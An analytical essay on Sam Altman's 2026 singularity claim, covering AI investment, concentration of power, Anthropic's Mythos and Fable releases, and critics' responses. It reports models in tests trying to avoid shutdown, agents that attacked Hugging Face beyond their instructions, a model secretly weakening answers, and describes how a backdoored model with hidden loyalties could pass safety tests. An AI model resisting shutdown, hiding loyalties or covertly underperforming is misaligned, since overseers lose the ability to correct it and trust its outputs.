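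Revenue doesn't currently pay for most of the chips. In 2025 OpenAI's revenue covered 38 percent of its spending, and investors expecting later revenue covered much of the rest. Amazon and Nvidia, which supplied $80 billion of the $110 billion in February, also sell computing to OpenAI, so some of their investment comes back to them as sales. In June Epoch AI also projected that the combined capital spending of the big cloud companies Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. A loop funded by expected revenue can move quickly, but it can also stop if investors change their minds.

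Even with enough money, somebody has to make the chips and power them. About 72 percent of the AI computing power shipped since 2022 has gone to the United States, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Yet the country depends on factories abroad, and in March Altman said he couldn't overstate "how scary this is to me". He added that the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC could do things that nobody else could. Coding agents can rewrite a program in minutes, but they can't yet pour concrete or install turbines, so this part of the loop still takes years.

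More chips improve models, but with diminishing returns. Under Altman's logarithmic rule, each equal step in intelligence requires ten times the resources, so with resources growing 2.5 times a year, each step takes about two and a half years. Any faster progress has to come from better algorithms. Faster engineering could help most there, because a new algorithm doesn't need a new factory. If agents become good enough at finding algorithms, the software part of the loop could speed up even if chip production doesn't, though the chips available for experiments would still limit it.

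### A singularity or an investment boom

Fast software work and heavy investment would be expected early in a singularity, but also in an ordinary investment boom around a useful new technology. In the 1840s, British railway companies raised enormous sums because investors expected traffic to keep growing, and trains were much faster than horses. Railways even helped to build more railways by carrying iron and coal to new lines. Although shareholders may have lost the ability to predict or steer what came next, other people did not.

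The evidence Altman offered in July doesn't distinguish a singularity from a boom. Neither does his trust in exponential curves, since a boom can also grow exponentially for years. The strongest point in favor of the singularity is that AI can do some of the work of improving itself, unlike the locomotives of the railway boom. The crucial question is how large a share of that work it does, and time horizons and experiments on automated AI research measure this more directly than sales figures do.

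Economic figures could still help distinguish a boom from a runaway. In a boom, progress should roughly follow spending on chips and engineers. In a runaway, each doubling of ability should take less time than the last, even when the number of chips and people grows at a constant rate. If AI systems and robots were also building the chip plants and power stations, construction times would fall sharply. Altman still asks for more electricians, which suggests that this work still depends on people.

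OpenAI's financial trouble might help test whether spending is driving its models' progress. If the company has to slow its purchases and its models still improve at an increasing rate, something other than increased spending must be responsible. If progress slows along with spending, an investment boom is the simpler explanation. The comparison would need care, because OpenAI could learn from its rivals' methods, and data centres it has already ordered will keep opening for some time after money runs short.

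A fall in AI share prices would do little to show whether the claim is true. Many British railway investors lost their money after 1845 even though the trains kept running.

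## The warning about AI authoritarianism

Altman told Morse that the future could go in very different directions. The bad outcome he described was "AI authoritarianism", in which a small group of people or companies decide that they must control AI, and through it the world. The VC Corner lists this as his top concern, ahead of machines turning on people.

The people Altman had in mind may mean well. He explained this more fully in a 23 August interview with the podcaster David Senra, which Wheatley (2026) covered in *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered*. Altman said some people are "so nervous about the magnitude of those risks" that they feel a need to protect the world and conclude that society should give up a lot of liberty for safety. The fear of losing control to machines could therefore leave a few people in control.

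He had earlier used "authoritarian" mainly to describe governments. In 2024 he called for "democratic AI" to defeat "authoritarian AI" (Ma, 2024, *Sam Altman issues call to arms to ensure 'democratic AI'*). *Sam Altman renews his 'democratic AI' pitch* (Stan, 2026) says he presented a choice between the United States and its allies building the technology and spreading its benefits, and authoritarian governments using it to entrench themselves. By 2025 he seemed less worried about companies. He told the broadcaster Tucker Carlson that he "used to worry a lot" about AI concentrating power in a handful of people or companies, but now expected everyone who embraced the technology to become much more powerful (The Singju Post, *Transcript*). He added that his view might change again, which it had by July 2026.

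Altman's proposed remedy in July was to make AI powerful, cheap and available to everyone, which he argued would prevent a small group from deciding the future for the rest. He told Senra that "society and the model will evolve together", so people would shape AI by using it.

### Freedom and safety in history

Altman also appealed to history, arguing in The VC Corner's paraphrase that "every historical trade of liberty for safety has been a long-term loss." The Cypriot newspaper Politis prints much the same claim as a direct quotation in *Sam Altman Reveals His Biggest Fear About Artificial Intelligence*. If he meant every trade, a single counterexample would refute the claim.

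Compulsory smallpox vaccination is one case in which people gave up some freedom, became much safer, and later got the freedom back. England made the vaccine compulsory for infants in 1853. Many parents resented this, and in 1898 Parliament exempted conscientious objectors. Vaccination, which was compulsory in many countries, eventually wiped out smallpox, and governments dropped the requirement after the World Health Organization declared the disease eradicated in 1980.

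The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 is closer to AI, because it is meant to keep a dangerous technology in few hands. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 or more countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them today, and the treaty is only part of the reason. It also has a drawback that Altman would recognise, since five countries kept their weapons while nearly all the others promised never to build any.

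Other cases support him. In 1942 the US government began interning about 120,000 people of Japanese descent, most of them citizens, and a federal commission later found no military necessity for it. In 1933 the German government suspended freedom of speech and assembly after the Reichstag fire, supposedly to protect the public, and the Nazis never restored them.

A major difference between these cases is whether anyone could end the restriction. Parliament had the power to amend the vaccination law and used it, but after 1933 no German court or parliament could overrule the government. Asking who imposes a restriction on AI and who can lift it is therefore more useful than assuming that every restriction will end badly.

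OpenAI doesn't follow Altman's rule either. Its filters normally stop its models from helping with hacking, which limits its users' freedom for the sake of safety. In October Altman said that the world should accept some harm from AI because of its benefits, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Sam Altman tells Politico the world "should accept some harm from AI"*. That position is more defensible because it at least acknowledges that freedom has downsides too.

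### How a few people could take power

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report for the research group Forethought, that sufficiently advanced AI could let a very small group, or even one person, seize power in an established democracy. Their forecast is about AI that can replace people in most of the important jobs, and no one has yet staged such a coup.

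Today, anyone who wants to seize power needs many people to cooperate. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners tried to take over the government, but an elite unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days. If machines that obey only their commander replace soldiers and officials, people will no longer be able to stop a coup by refusing orders.

If a plot needs n people, and each has an independent 5 percent chance of refusing or exposing it, the plot survives with probability 0.95^n. For 100 people that is about 0.6 percent, but if AI systems that always comply replace 90 of them, it rises to about 60 percent. Real refusals aren't independent, because one officer's refusal can encourage others, but replacing the officers removes that check too.

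Altman's remedy does little about this. If machines replace soldiers, citizens with excellent AI models can't refuse orders in the soldiers' place, and cheap AI makes the replacement easier. Davidson and colleagues proposed rules on how governments may use advanced AI. They also wanted governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers, so that no single supplier or commander could subvert all of it.

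AI systems could also have hidden loyalties. The head of an AI company might secretly train a model to serve him. The model might pass every safety test and act on that loyalty only after an army had installed the model in its robots. If the model also helped train its successors, it could pass the loyalty on to them.

Wide access makes it more likely that someone will notice odd behaviour, but it also spreads the compromised model to more places. Ordinary users would probably never trigger a loyalty that only a particular military order activates. Outside experts would need to inspect how the company trained the model, which a subscription doesn't let them do.

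Altman's remedy works best against exclusive access, where a few insiders have much better AI than everyone else and use it for hacking, persuasion, weapons design or planning. Even then, it matters how soon the others catch up. If insiders get each model g months early, and some capability doubles every d months, their lead is a factor of

2^(g/d)

With a doubling time of four months, those who get the model two months early are ahead by a factor of 1.4. If the doubling time fell to half a month, they would be ahead by a factor of 16. So a promise of later access protects everyone else less as the world gets closer to a singularity.

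OpenAI itself has such a head start. On 1 August it announced that an internal version of its Astra model had produced advances on ten major open mathematical problems, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026). A month later the public still couldn't use Astra. In an interview Axios (2026) published on 3 September, Altman said OpenAI had "much, much, much more capable models coming soon".

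Davidson and colleagues recommended that AI companies share their best systems with multiple stakeholders, a narrower remedy than giving everyone access. *How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a risk of wider access. As strong hacking abilities spread to more companies and eventually to open models, fewer people are needed to disrupt a country's vital systems at a critical moment. Wide access would shrink the most powerful group's lead, but it would also give many smaller groups a better chance to do damage.

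### Whom Altman meant

In the published quotations from the July interview, Altman does not say who he was warning about. Politis, drawing on *Business Insider*, reported the warning alongside a dispute about open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) so that anyone can download and run them. Microsoft, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Google had signed a letter urging Washington not to restrict such models. Anthropic was the only leading AI developer that neither signed nor publicly backed the letter. That makes it the obvious candidate, though Politis did not say so.

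Reporters were more direct after the August interview. Wheatley called Altman's remarks "almost certainly a thinly veiled reference" to Dario Amodei, and *Business Insider* also thought he probably meant Amodei, according to 凤凰网's *奥特曼：担心AI落入少数强权之手 有些人过于紧张* (2026). This is a reasonable reading of his August remarks. He may well have meant Amodei in July too, but nobody has shown that he did.

The charge oversimplifies Amodei's proposals. In July, Amodei called for mandatory safety testing and tighter controls on chips and on distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a better one. According to Axios, he did not support a blanket ban on open-weight models. His proposals would give the government more power, which Altman also wants. Altman told reporters in July that OpenAI researchers had helped shape a petition in which more than 1,200 employees of AI companies asked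 Washington to build tools for slowing AI development if necessary. Revell (2026) reported in *Sam Altman identifies two biggest risks facing AI's future* that Altman welcomed a federal AI safety framework in September.

By September he was giving equal weight to the danger he had played down in July. In a post on X quoted in *Sam Altman reveals the 2 AI threats that scare him most* (Scribner, 2026), he named loss of human control over AI and concentration of power as the two ways progress could go very badly. He wanted a "narrow middle path" between them. That position makes it harder for him to accuse Amodei of excessive fear, since he evidently shares much of it.

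### The limited release of Claude Mythos Preview

Altman's warning fits some of Anthropic's actions better than it fits Amodei's proposals. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to make generally available. It gave access to 11 partners, including Apple, Google and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software.

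Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gives security as the reason. The model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One, in the security-focused system OpenBSD, was 27 years old and let an attacker crash any machine by connecting to it. Another, in the video software FFmpeg, was in a line of code that automated tools had tested five million times without detecting it. Anyone with the model could use such flaws to break in, so Anthropic wanted defenders to find and fix them first.

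By June the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical, and Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says the bottleneck had moved from finding flaws to checking, reporting and fixing them. Anthropic was adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to the project, many of them in power, water and healthcare. It expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months.

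A head start helps only if defenders use it to fix nearly every flaw. Suppose a program has 100 flaws and an attacker with a strong model has a 10 percent chance of finding each one. If the defenders fix 90, the attacker still has a 65 percent chance of finding at least one of the remaining ten. If they fix 99, the chance drops to 10 percent.

The independent developer Simon Willison thought the risks were credible and called the extra time for trusted teams "a reasonable trade-off". Altman thought Anthropic was using fear as a sales tactic. He compared its message to telling people you have built a bomb and are about to drop it on them, then adding, "We will sell you a bomb shelter for $100 million." The comparison is unfair on one point, because Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in free use of the model to the project, and participants would pay only after that.

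Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* sympathised with people who consider such announcements scaremongering for marketing purposes, since Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a version of Mythos with safeguards, only two months later. But a two-month delay would also make sense if Anthropic was trying to gain time, and it had said from the start that it hoped to offer models of this class widely. The timing is still awkward, because on 2 June Anthropic wrote that, to its knowledge, no developer had safeguards strong enough for a general release of Mythos-level abilities, and Fable 5 came out a week later. The most likely explanation is that Fable's safeguards blocked much of the useful security work along with the dangerous requests. In October Anthropic introduced three levels of access with looser blocking for security professionals it had vetted.

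Fable 5 gave critics a better argument than Mythos had. Anthropic restricted the use of Fable 5 for building competing language models, and at first it secretly weakened the model's answers when it detected such work. After a backlash, it agreed to tell users when it weakened answers, but it kept the restriction. The AI researcher Andrew Ng, in *Open Platforms Beat Power Plays* (2026), accepted the limits on hacking and biological weapons but called the limit on building competing models "a raw demonstration of power". Anthropic had used safety as a reason to decide who else could advance AI, which is close to what Altman warned of.

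Washington then showed that a government can do the same on a larger scale. It required a licence before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, even inside the United States, and Anthropic responded by switching off Fable 5 for everyone. Kahn (2026) wrote in *Fable and Mythos are back* that the government had lifted the controls by early July but had still not set transparent rules for future releases. Ng expected other countries to invest more in AI that no foreign company or government can turn off.

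### Cheap AI from a powerful company

OpenAI is one of the few companies that could do what Altman fears. It also sells AI, so a policy of cheap AI for everyone would be good for its business. These are reasons to look for commitments that would limit OpenAI as well as its rivals, though they don't make his argument wrong.

Low prices are not such a commitment, even at the low margins Altman had told Patrick Collison he would accept. A company that serves billions of people at low prices may have more influence over them than one that charges a few banks high prices, especially if the customers' other software comes to depend on it. In the Truthout article *Big Tech's Debate Over "Open" and "Safe" AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned*, Scott (2026) made the broader complaint that the industry's two rival camps are leading to the same future.

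One could reply that Altman doesn't ask people to rely on his good intentions. When a Bloomberg reporter asked him in 2023 why people should trust him with so much power, he said, "You shouldn't." Marcus (2026), in *Sam Altman says trust me*, agrees and concludes that federal regulation is necessary, because OpenAI needs money and has, in his view, already compromised safety for market share. Altman has since said that government, not any one company, should make decisions about slowing AI development. That answers part of the objection, though OpenAI would still decide most other things, such as which uses to forbid and whom to serve first.

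### Whether abundance requires open weights

The owner of a rented model can raise the price, change the model, forbid a use or close a user's account. The loss of Fable 5 in June shows how quickly access can end, even for users who have broken no rule. If Altman is worried that a few companies will decide for everyone else, cheap rented access would still let them do so.

Competition helps to some extent, because a customer whom one company refuses can go to another, unless all the companies adopt the same restriction or the government imposes one on them. The law could also require companies to serve everyone on equal terms, as it often does with electricity suppliers. Altman's argument therefore requires access that the seller can't take back. Open weights provide that most directly, but they aren't strictly necessary.

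OpenAI released two open-weight models in 2025, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, and signed the July letter supporting open weights, but it keeps its strongest models closed. After the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a powerful open-weight model, Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, warned that the open approach risked making AI "ungovernable" (Dellinger, 2026, *The Great Freakout Over Open-Source AI Has Begun*). Ball said he might accept open weights at K3's level of risk, so his concern was mostly about stronger future models.

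Kimi K3 also complicates the contrast Altman drew in 2024 between democratic and authoritarian AI. A Chinese company gave people everywhere a model that no American company could withdraw, while the most powerful American models remained under their makers' control. That makes users less dependent on American companies, though it is not a measure of political freedom in China.

The main objection to open weights is that they also help attackers. A company can block dangerous requests to a closed model and ban the people who make them. Once the weights are public, anyone with enough computing power can remove the safeguards, and nobody can recall the copies. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, replies that open models give defenders more tools. Many defenders would benefit, particularly the small organisations that Anthropic was unlikely to choose as partners. But defenders have to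 fix a flaw on every machine, because an attacker needs only one that still has it.

A compromise would be to release each model's weights after a delay long enough for defenders to use the model to find and fix vulnerabilities, but short enough to stop insiders from gaining a decisive lead. If AI progress keeps accelerating, there may be no such delay.

Open weights would not spread power evenly, because running a model takes chips and electricity. A person with one chip and a company with 100,000 can download the same model, but the company can do 100,000 times as much with it.

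## How researchers and the press around the world responded

Altman's warning about a few people controlling AI got much less attention than his remark about the singularity. PULSE's *Sam Altman says we are in the singularity* (2026), a page from an automatic news tracker, lists 25 articles from 20 outlets over about two days. Seventeen of the headlines mention the singularity and three mention the danger of concentrated control. The count overstates how many newsrooms did their own reporting, because three of the 25 were Yahoo copies of articles by *Business Insider* and ABC News.

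### How the remark changed in retelling

Altman had said "We are now, like, in the singularity" and "This is the moment", then added that no single moment is the tipping point. *Business Insider*, one of the first outlets on PULSE's list, based its headline on the first two statements. Life.ru (2026), a Russian news site that credited *Business Insider* for the story, asked in its headline whether AI was getting out of control and announced an "era of singularity".

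In Israel, The Jerusalem Post dated the remark to Friday instead of Saturday. It reported that OpenAI was working with models at "the singularity point", where AI gets better results than people, and it dropped the "like" from the quotation. 凤凰网's *OpenAI CEO奥尔特曼：人类已经进入了“奇点”时代* (2026), a Chinese report by the technology site IT Home, translated the "like" as 差不多, "more or less", which made Altman sound less certain than he was. But its headline said, without qualification, that humanity had already entered the singularity era.

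Altman said "we" were in the singularity. Al Jazeera's *Sam Altman says AI has entered ‘singularity’* and Mullick's (2026) *Sam Altman says AI has entered ‘singularity’ era* made AI the subject instead, which sounds more like a technical threshold. ABC News changed his claim the most. Its opening sentence attributed to Altman the outlet's own definition of the singularity, AI that can improve itself.

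Other outlets changed the tone of Altman's remark. The *Times of India* called it "another warning" in a headline, although Altman had said he was excited. The Malaysian site SAYS wrote that tech leaders had dismissed the singularity as speculation a decade ago, whereas Altman had only described people talking about it unseriously over lunch. Both SAYS and the Chinese report added references to Skynet, the murderous computer system in the *Terminator* films.

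ABC News, The Jerusalem Post and the Chinese report all left out Altman's statement that there is no single tipping point. Al Jazeera conveyed the idea by saying that people are moving into the singularity gradually, and Küstür's Turkish report conveyed it too. Quiroz-Gutierrez took the gradual version from Altman's 2025 essay and saw a problem with it: people could treat each new AI ability as another sign that the transformation has arrived.

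These omissions affected the debate, because many people responded to the claim that AI has crossed a threshold. Altman is partly responsible for that reading, since he said "This is the moment" and offered no definition that would have corrected it.

### Whether a frozen model rules out a singularity

Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter gave the most detailed reply in an article for The Conversation, which their university reprinted on 31 July as *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (University of Sydney, 2026). They defined the singularity by two features, machine intelligence that exceeds human intelligence and repeated self-improvement by the machine. They argued that the systems Altman sells have neither. They credited this definition to Vinge, although he required only the first feature and expected the second to follow.

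They started from the fact that a model's weights are set during training and don't change while it runs. The model that broke into Hugging Face therefore "was identical afterwards to what it had been before" and had learned nothing. Between prompts, they wrote, a model is only a static mathematical object.

This is right about the weights, but people use whole systems, and the model is one part of them. Let w stand for the weights, x for a request and m for the notes an agent has kept. One step of the agent's work is then

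(y, m′) = f_w(x, m)

where y is what the agent does and m′ is the updated set of notes. The weights stay the same throughout, yet the same request can get a different response next week because the notes have changed. The agents that attacked Hugging Face worked this way, through their shared message board. The model had learned nothing, but the group had.

Notes are in some respects a poor substitute for learning, because the agent has to find the right note and fit it into its input, and a written tip doesn't give the model a skill it lacks. Current products freeze a model's weights after training, but engineers are trying to change that. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder who writes a newsletter on AI research, quotes the start-up Noeri as saying that most AI is "trained once and then frozen". Noeri is working on models that learn after deployment.

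Riemer and Peter also argued that an agent holds no goals of its own, because the surrounding software has to feed the goal back in at every step. An agent does nothing without that software and a prompt, but companies supply both, and a simple timer can restart the loop. The prompt also can't be the source of everything an agent pursues. The agents that attacked Hugging Face went beyond their instructions, and their readiness to do so must have come at least partly from training, and therefore from the weights.

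Their second objection was that AI can't make itself smarter, because a better model requires another training run, with data that people have curated, tens of thousands of chips and a great deal of energy. They acknowledged that models already generate training data, tune prompts and write the software around themselves. But they wrote that a model never edits its own weights as it runs, and that people start every round of improvement.

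The point about editing weights only slightly weakens Good's argument. Good's machine only had to design a better machine, just as an engineer can design a better computer without operating on his own brain. Models help to build their successors. Hoque, in *Frankenstein has left the laboratory, says the man selling Frankensteins*, mentions Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which uses Gemini models to find better algorithms, including some for training Gemini. He also reports Anthropic's figure that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code merged into the company's codebase.

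The point about people starting every round is much stronger. *Beyond Superintelligence* (2026) describes four stages of automation that are easy to confuse:

- An agent writes a program, tests it and repairs the errors. The model behind it may stay exactly the same.
- An automated research system repeats experiments and proposes changes to models, while people may still choose the problem and decide what counts as success.
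- In a closed research loop, the AI proposes a change, makes it, evaluates the result and uses that to plan the next experiment.
- In recursive self-improvement, the system also gets better at producing improvements.

AlphaEvolve reaches the second stage and, for problems a computer can score automatically, arguably the third. Neither AlphaEvolve nor the share of code that Claude writes is evidence of the fourth. Claude could write all of Anthropic's code while the company's programmers still made every important decision about the next model.

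Specialists in self-improving AI disagree about how far off the last stage is. The computer scientist Jeff Clune told Der Spiegel (2026) that the field is where image generation was a decade ago, shortly before it improved dramatically, and that solutions to all the obstacles exist and need only refinement. Clune may be right, but he compared the field to a technology that we already know succeeded. Zitong Yang, who defended a dissertation on the subject at Stanford in March and was about to join OpenAI, said in June that algorithmic self-improvement still depends on humans. One of his two reasons concerned how an AI system arrives at its goals.

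Riemer and Peter's third objection is to the word "surpass". People learn through living bodies that have needs, while a model is trained on more text than anyone could read in a thousand lifetimes. It outperforms nearly everyone at drafting a contract but fails at things any child can do. There is "no single ladder that humans and machines are climbing", they wrote, so it makes no sense to ask which is more intelligent.

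This is a good objection for today's systems, and it counts against any report that defined the singularity as the point where AI overtakes people. It doesn't rule out the comparison for future systems, because an AI that beat people at every task would be more capable however the tasks were weighted. Today AI is better at some tasks and people are better at others, so the answer depends on the weights. An intelligence explosion doesn't require a common scale, as Chalmers shows with a version of the argument that doesn't rely on general intelligence.

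### Bostrom's black hole

Nick Bostrom took a position between Altman's and the Sydney researchers'. The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* quotes him as telling *Business Insider* that AI shows the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement but isn't capable of continual learning, which would let it keep learning from its work after training ends. He compared using current AI to working with a brilliant and very well-educated recruit for whom it is "always their first day at the job".

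Riemer and Peter took this same fact to show what kind of thing a model is, but Bostrom concluded from it that AI still lacks an ability it might acquire.

Bostrom also compared the singularity to falling into a black hole, to explain why people might not know they are in it. At some point the person glides over the event horizon and can never return, yet "everything still seems the same as before". Altman had used the event horizon metaphor in 2025 to announce that the takeoff had begun.

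The physics supports him if the black hole is large. A falling person feels only the difference in gravity between head and feet, and at the horizon this difference is inversely proportional to the square of the black hole's mass. For a black hole with ten times the mass of the Sun, the difference over a two-metre body is about 20 million times the Earth's gravity, so the person would die well before reaching the horizon. The black hole at the centre of the Milky Way is about four million times as massive as the Sun, and the difference at its horizon is about a ten-thousandth of the Earth's gravity, too little to feel.

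Physicists define a black hole's horizon only by whether light that starts there can ever escape, which depends partly on what falls in later. Similarly, whether people had passed a point of no return in AI by July 2026 would depend on whether anyone could still have changed course afterwards, and no measurement made that month could settle it.

The comparison to crossing a black hole's horizon doesn't support Altman's claim, because a traveller who notices nothing odd may still be far from the horizon. Astronomers can calculate where a horizon lies because they have a well-tested theory of gravity, and nobody has a comparable theory of AI. The comparison also assumes that there is no way back, which critics deny. Marcus, for one, insisted that people can still switch the systems off.

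The neuroscientist Anil Seth reached a similar view for a different reason. In Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity*, he said that people will be able to identify the singularity only in hindsight, because an exponential curve looks much the same from every point on it.

Seth thought the singularity had not arrived. It has "got to be good at everything and change everything", he said, and AI is still weak at common-sense reasoning and at doing things in the physical world. This is a stricter standard than Good's, since a system could be bad at physical tasks such as folding laundry and still design its successor.

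### Critics who were worried anyway

Critics who rejected Altman's claim were still concerned about AI. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a research professor at the University of Cambridge, told Al Jazeera that the singularity is the point where AI transforms civilisation in ways people cannot control or predict, most likely by rapidly designing its own successors. "We aren't there yet," he said. He preferred Hassabis's image of the foothills, because AI was already producing breakthroughs in mathematics, taking over programming and creating large new cybersecurity threats.

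He was more alarmed than Altman about what comes next. He said that in tests the most advanced models frequently try to avoid being shut down, and that more capable ones will be better at getting around a kill switch. He wanted developers to combine kill switches with careful monitoring and research on making models accept a shutdown. If the current problems persist, he thought, the leading companies might have to slow down together. He argued for planning early because people will have little control once a singularity has come.

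Robert Szczerba, a technology executive writing in *Forbes*, accepted part of Altman's claim. According to *The Week*, he thought a "gentler singularity" might be under way, with AI steadily changing work and research, but saw no evidence of a runaway cycle beyond human control. He wanted business owners to know what their AI systems could do without supervision, and what evidence would show that the systems' autonomy was growing faster than the owners' controls.

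That second question is useful because a company could answer it with numbers. Each month, it could record how long its agents work unsupervised and how long its staff take to notice and stop an agent that has gone wrong. If the unsupervised time keeps doubling while the response time stays the same, the company is measurably losing control. After OpenAI resumed its hacking test in July, its response time was eleven days.

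Matteo Wong and a co-author argued in *The Atlantic*'s "The Singularity Is Not What It Seems" that Altman had replaced the classical idea with a slow social and industrial process. This describes his essay and his July qualification well, though Kurzweil had already described a long transition in 2005. The slow version is far easier to defend because few people doubt that AI is changing industry, but that claim doesn't need the word "singularity".

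### Hype and motives

Jensen Huang, then the chief executive of Nvidia, dismissed talk of the singularity and of conscious AI as speculative and "made up", according to The Week. The Chinese report of 27 July already described these comments as recent, so he may have made them before Altman's interview came out. Neither account gives an argument. Huang also grouped two separate ideas, since a machine could design better machines without being conscious. By September he was saying that "there is a 0% chance" of an AI doomsday, a figure no evidence could justify, and that AI leaders who talk of one must have ulterior motives, according to Hong (2026) in *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*.

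Others questioned Altman's own motives. Andreas Dengel of DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, considers the singularity a long-term possibility. He pointed out that Altman is a businessman as well as a researcher, so his statements shape expectations and attract investment. Jon Crowcroft, a professor of communications systems at Cambridge, told Live Science that Musk and the people at OpenAI and Anthropic were "talking nonsense just to keep the hype afloat".

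The suspicion is reasonable, because OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public that summer. But having a motive to make a claim doesn't make the claim false. Huang had a motive too, since his company sold AI chips and could lose sales if frightened governments slowed AI down.

Crowcroft agreed that AI is slowly becoming the main tool for improving AI, and mentioned that OpenAI had recently used AI agents to rewrite its data centres' networking software. But he said that people have used tools to make better tools since the age of flint, and that programmers have done so for as long as they have had compilers, which translate code into a form a computer can run.

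Compilers show both what is right about this and what it leaves out. When programmers use a new compiler that produces faster programs to compile its own source code, the result is a faster compiler. Repeating the step gains nothing, because the faster compiler translates the same code into the same program. A compiler can't devise better ways to write compilers, but an AI system might. If its successor can devise still better ones, the process can continue, and the history of flint tools is then a poor guide.

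### Those who agreed with Altman

Musk was the best-known supporter. According to Live Science, he cited AI systems that had hacked outside organisations and solved open mathematical problems. These examples are evidence of growing ability, but they do not show AI systems building better AI systems.

Yaniv Romano, an associate professor at the Technion in Israel, gave Altman more careful support. He told The Jerusalem Post that humanity might have reached the singularity, taking Altman to mean that AI has become better than people at solving problems. The newspaper wrote that AI can now solve mathematical problems humans can't, but Romano's example was a problem that was impossible for a person "who is not highly trained" in such work. This is weaker evidence, because a pocket calculator can also solve problems of that kind. The unit distance conjecture would have been a better example, because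 highly trained people had failed to solve it for decades.

Romano mostly warned about checking the models' answers. If a model produces 1,000 results and an expert needs a week to check each one, checking them all takes about 19 years of work. He expected this to be a much heavier burden than building the models. He also feared that scholars who grow up letting AI think for them will be unable to check its work. He said companies now hire the best mathematicians to do the checking, and asked whom they would hire in one or two decades.

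In mathematics, software can take over much of this work. When an AI system proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture about quantum computers in November, the proof assistant Lean checked every step. People still have to make sure that the formal statement says what they meant, and no such program exists for medical treatments or economic policies. In those fields, Romano's concern relates to the older meaning of "singularity", because people who can't tell whether an answer is right can't use it to guide their decisions. Technion's *What Happens When Artificial Intelligence Solves Problems Humans Cannot?* (2026), a summary that Romano's faculty published on 6 September, gave this question more space than his agreement with Altman.

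The Aaronson-Ambainis proof also prompted Clark to write that "we are in the singularity", or at least in its early stages. He defined the singularity as a period characterized by its pace of scientific and technological progress. His support carries some weight because he works for Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, though Anthropic also benefits when people believe that AI is advancing at historic speed.

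### Disputes over facts and disputes over the word

One way to separate the two is to ask whether the people who disagree would predict different outcomes. Clune and Yang might well make different predictions about how soon AI research can run without people, and Bostrom and the Sydney researchers about whether learning after deployment would change much. Dengel, who sees the singularity as a distant possibility, would presumably consider self-improving AI within a few years less likely than Clune would. Marcus and Ó hÉigeartaigh agree that people can still shut AI down but may differ on how long that will last. These disagreements are about facts, and time or experiments can settle most of them.

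Romano and the Sydney researchers might make few conflicting predictions. Both accept that AI beats most people at some difficult tasks, and Romano calls that a singularity because he thinks Altman meant nothing more. Szczerba and Altman both describe a gradual change in work and research. Hassabis's "foothills" and Clark's "early stages" could be two names for the same situation, and no experiment could show that one name is correct.

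It is hard to tell whether Altman's claim can be tested, because news outlets reported it differently. ABC News reported that he said AI can now improve itself, which is a factual claim that evidence could refute. Al Jazeera's report describes a gradual change, and calling that "the singularity" is mostly a choice of word unless Altman says what people should expect to see if he is wrong.

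## Gary Marcus's rebuttal

Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus of psychology and neural science at New York University and a long-standing critic of the technology behind chatbots, rejected the claim in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*. Altman had not defined the singularity, so Marcus went through several meanings that other people have given the word and argued that the world of mid-2026 met none of them. "No matter how you slice it, we just are not actually there yet," he wrote.

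If Marcus is right about every meaning of "singularity", it doesn't matter which one Altman had in mind. But Marcus left out the gradual sense, in which AI overtakes people at one mental task after another. He might not dispute Altman's claim in that sense, since he wrote that intelligence has many dimensions and that AI may have made a lot of progress on some of them. He also based part of his argument on jobs and wealth, which are not part of Good's or Vinge's definition.

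### Rehiring and the missing abundance

Marcus began with what he calls the Klarna Effect, in which employers boast of cutting staff thanks to AI and then quietly hire people again. The name comes from Klarna, a Swedish payments company that said in 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer-service agents, then went back to hiring people the next year.

His evidence is a passage from *The Wall Street Journal* reporting that large employers were starting to add staff again. Some executives told the newspaper that "the costs and limitations of AI now demand that more people be added". According to the same passage, the increase may be modest, and economic uncertainty was one reason companies had held back before. Some of the hiring would therefore have happened however good AI had become.

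This is fair evidence against the claim that AI has surpassed people in general, which is how *Fortune* defined the singularity. If AI did every job better and more cheaply, companies would not have to hire people because of its limitations. But rehiring is weak evidence about whether AI can do AI research. A customer-service agent has to handle angry callers and cases the company never foresaw, while a research system can make progress by running thousands of experiments and keeping the few that work.

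The Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan gave another reason not to judge AI by employment. In a July keynote, published as *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026), he argued that no milestone in a company's laboratory will suddenly put everyone out of work. He thinks people should treat AI as a normal technology unless something like recursive self-improvement breaks the pattern, so he doesn't side with Altman. But if he is right about jobs, an intelligence explosion could begin while call centres are still hiring.

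Marcus also observed that we have not reached the "age of abundance" that Musk and the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis expect from AI. He gave no figures in the post but returned to the subject that autumn. *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* (Marcus, 2026), published on 2 September, cited disappointing new estimates from the San Francisco Fed of total-factor productivity, which measures how much an economy produces from a given amount of labour and capital. *Will Generative AI do more harm than good?* (Marcus, 2026) cited Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, who had argued that many of the promised benefits were not appearing.

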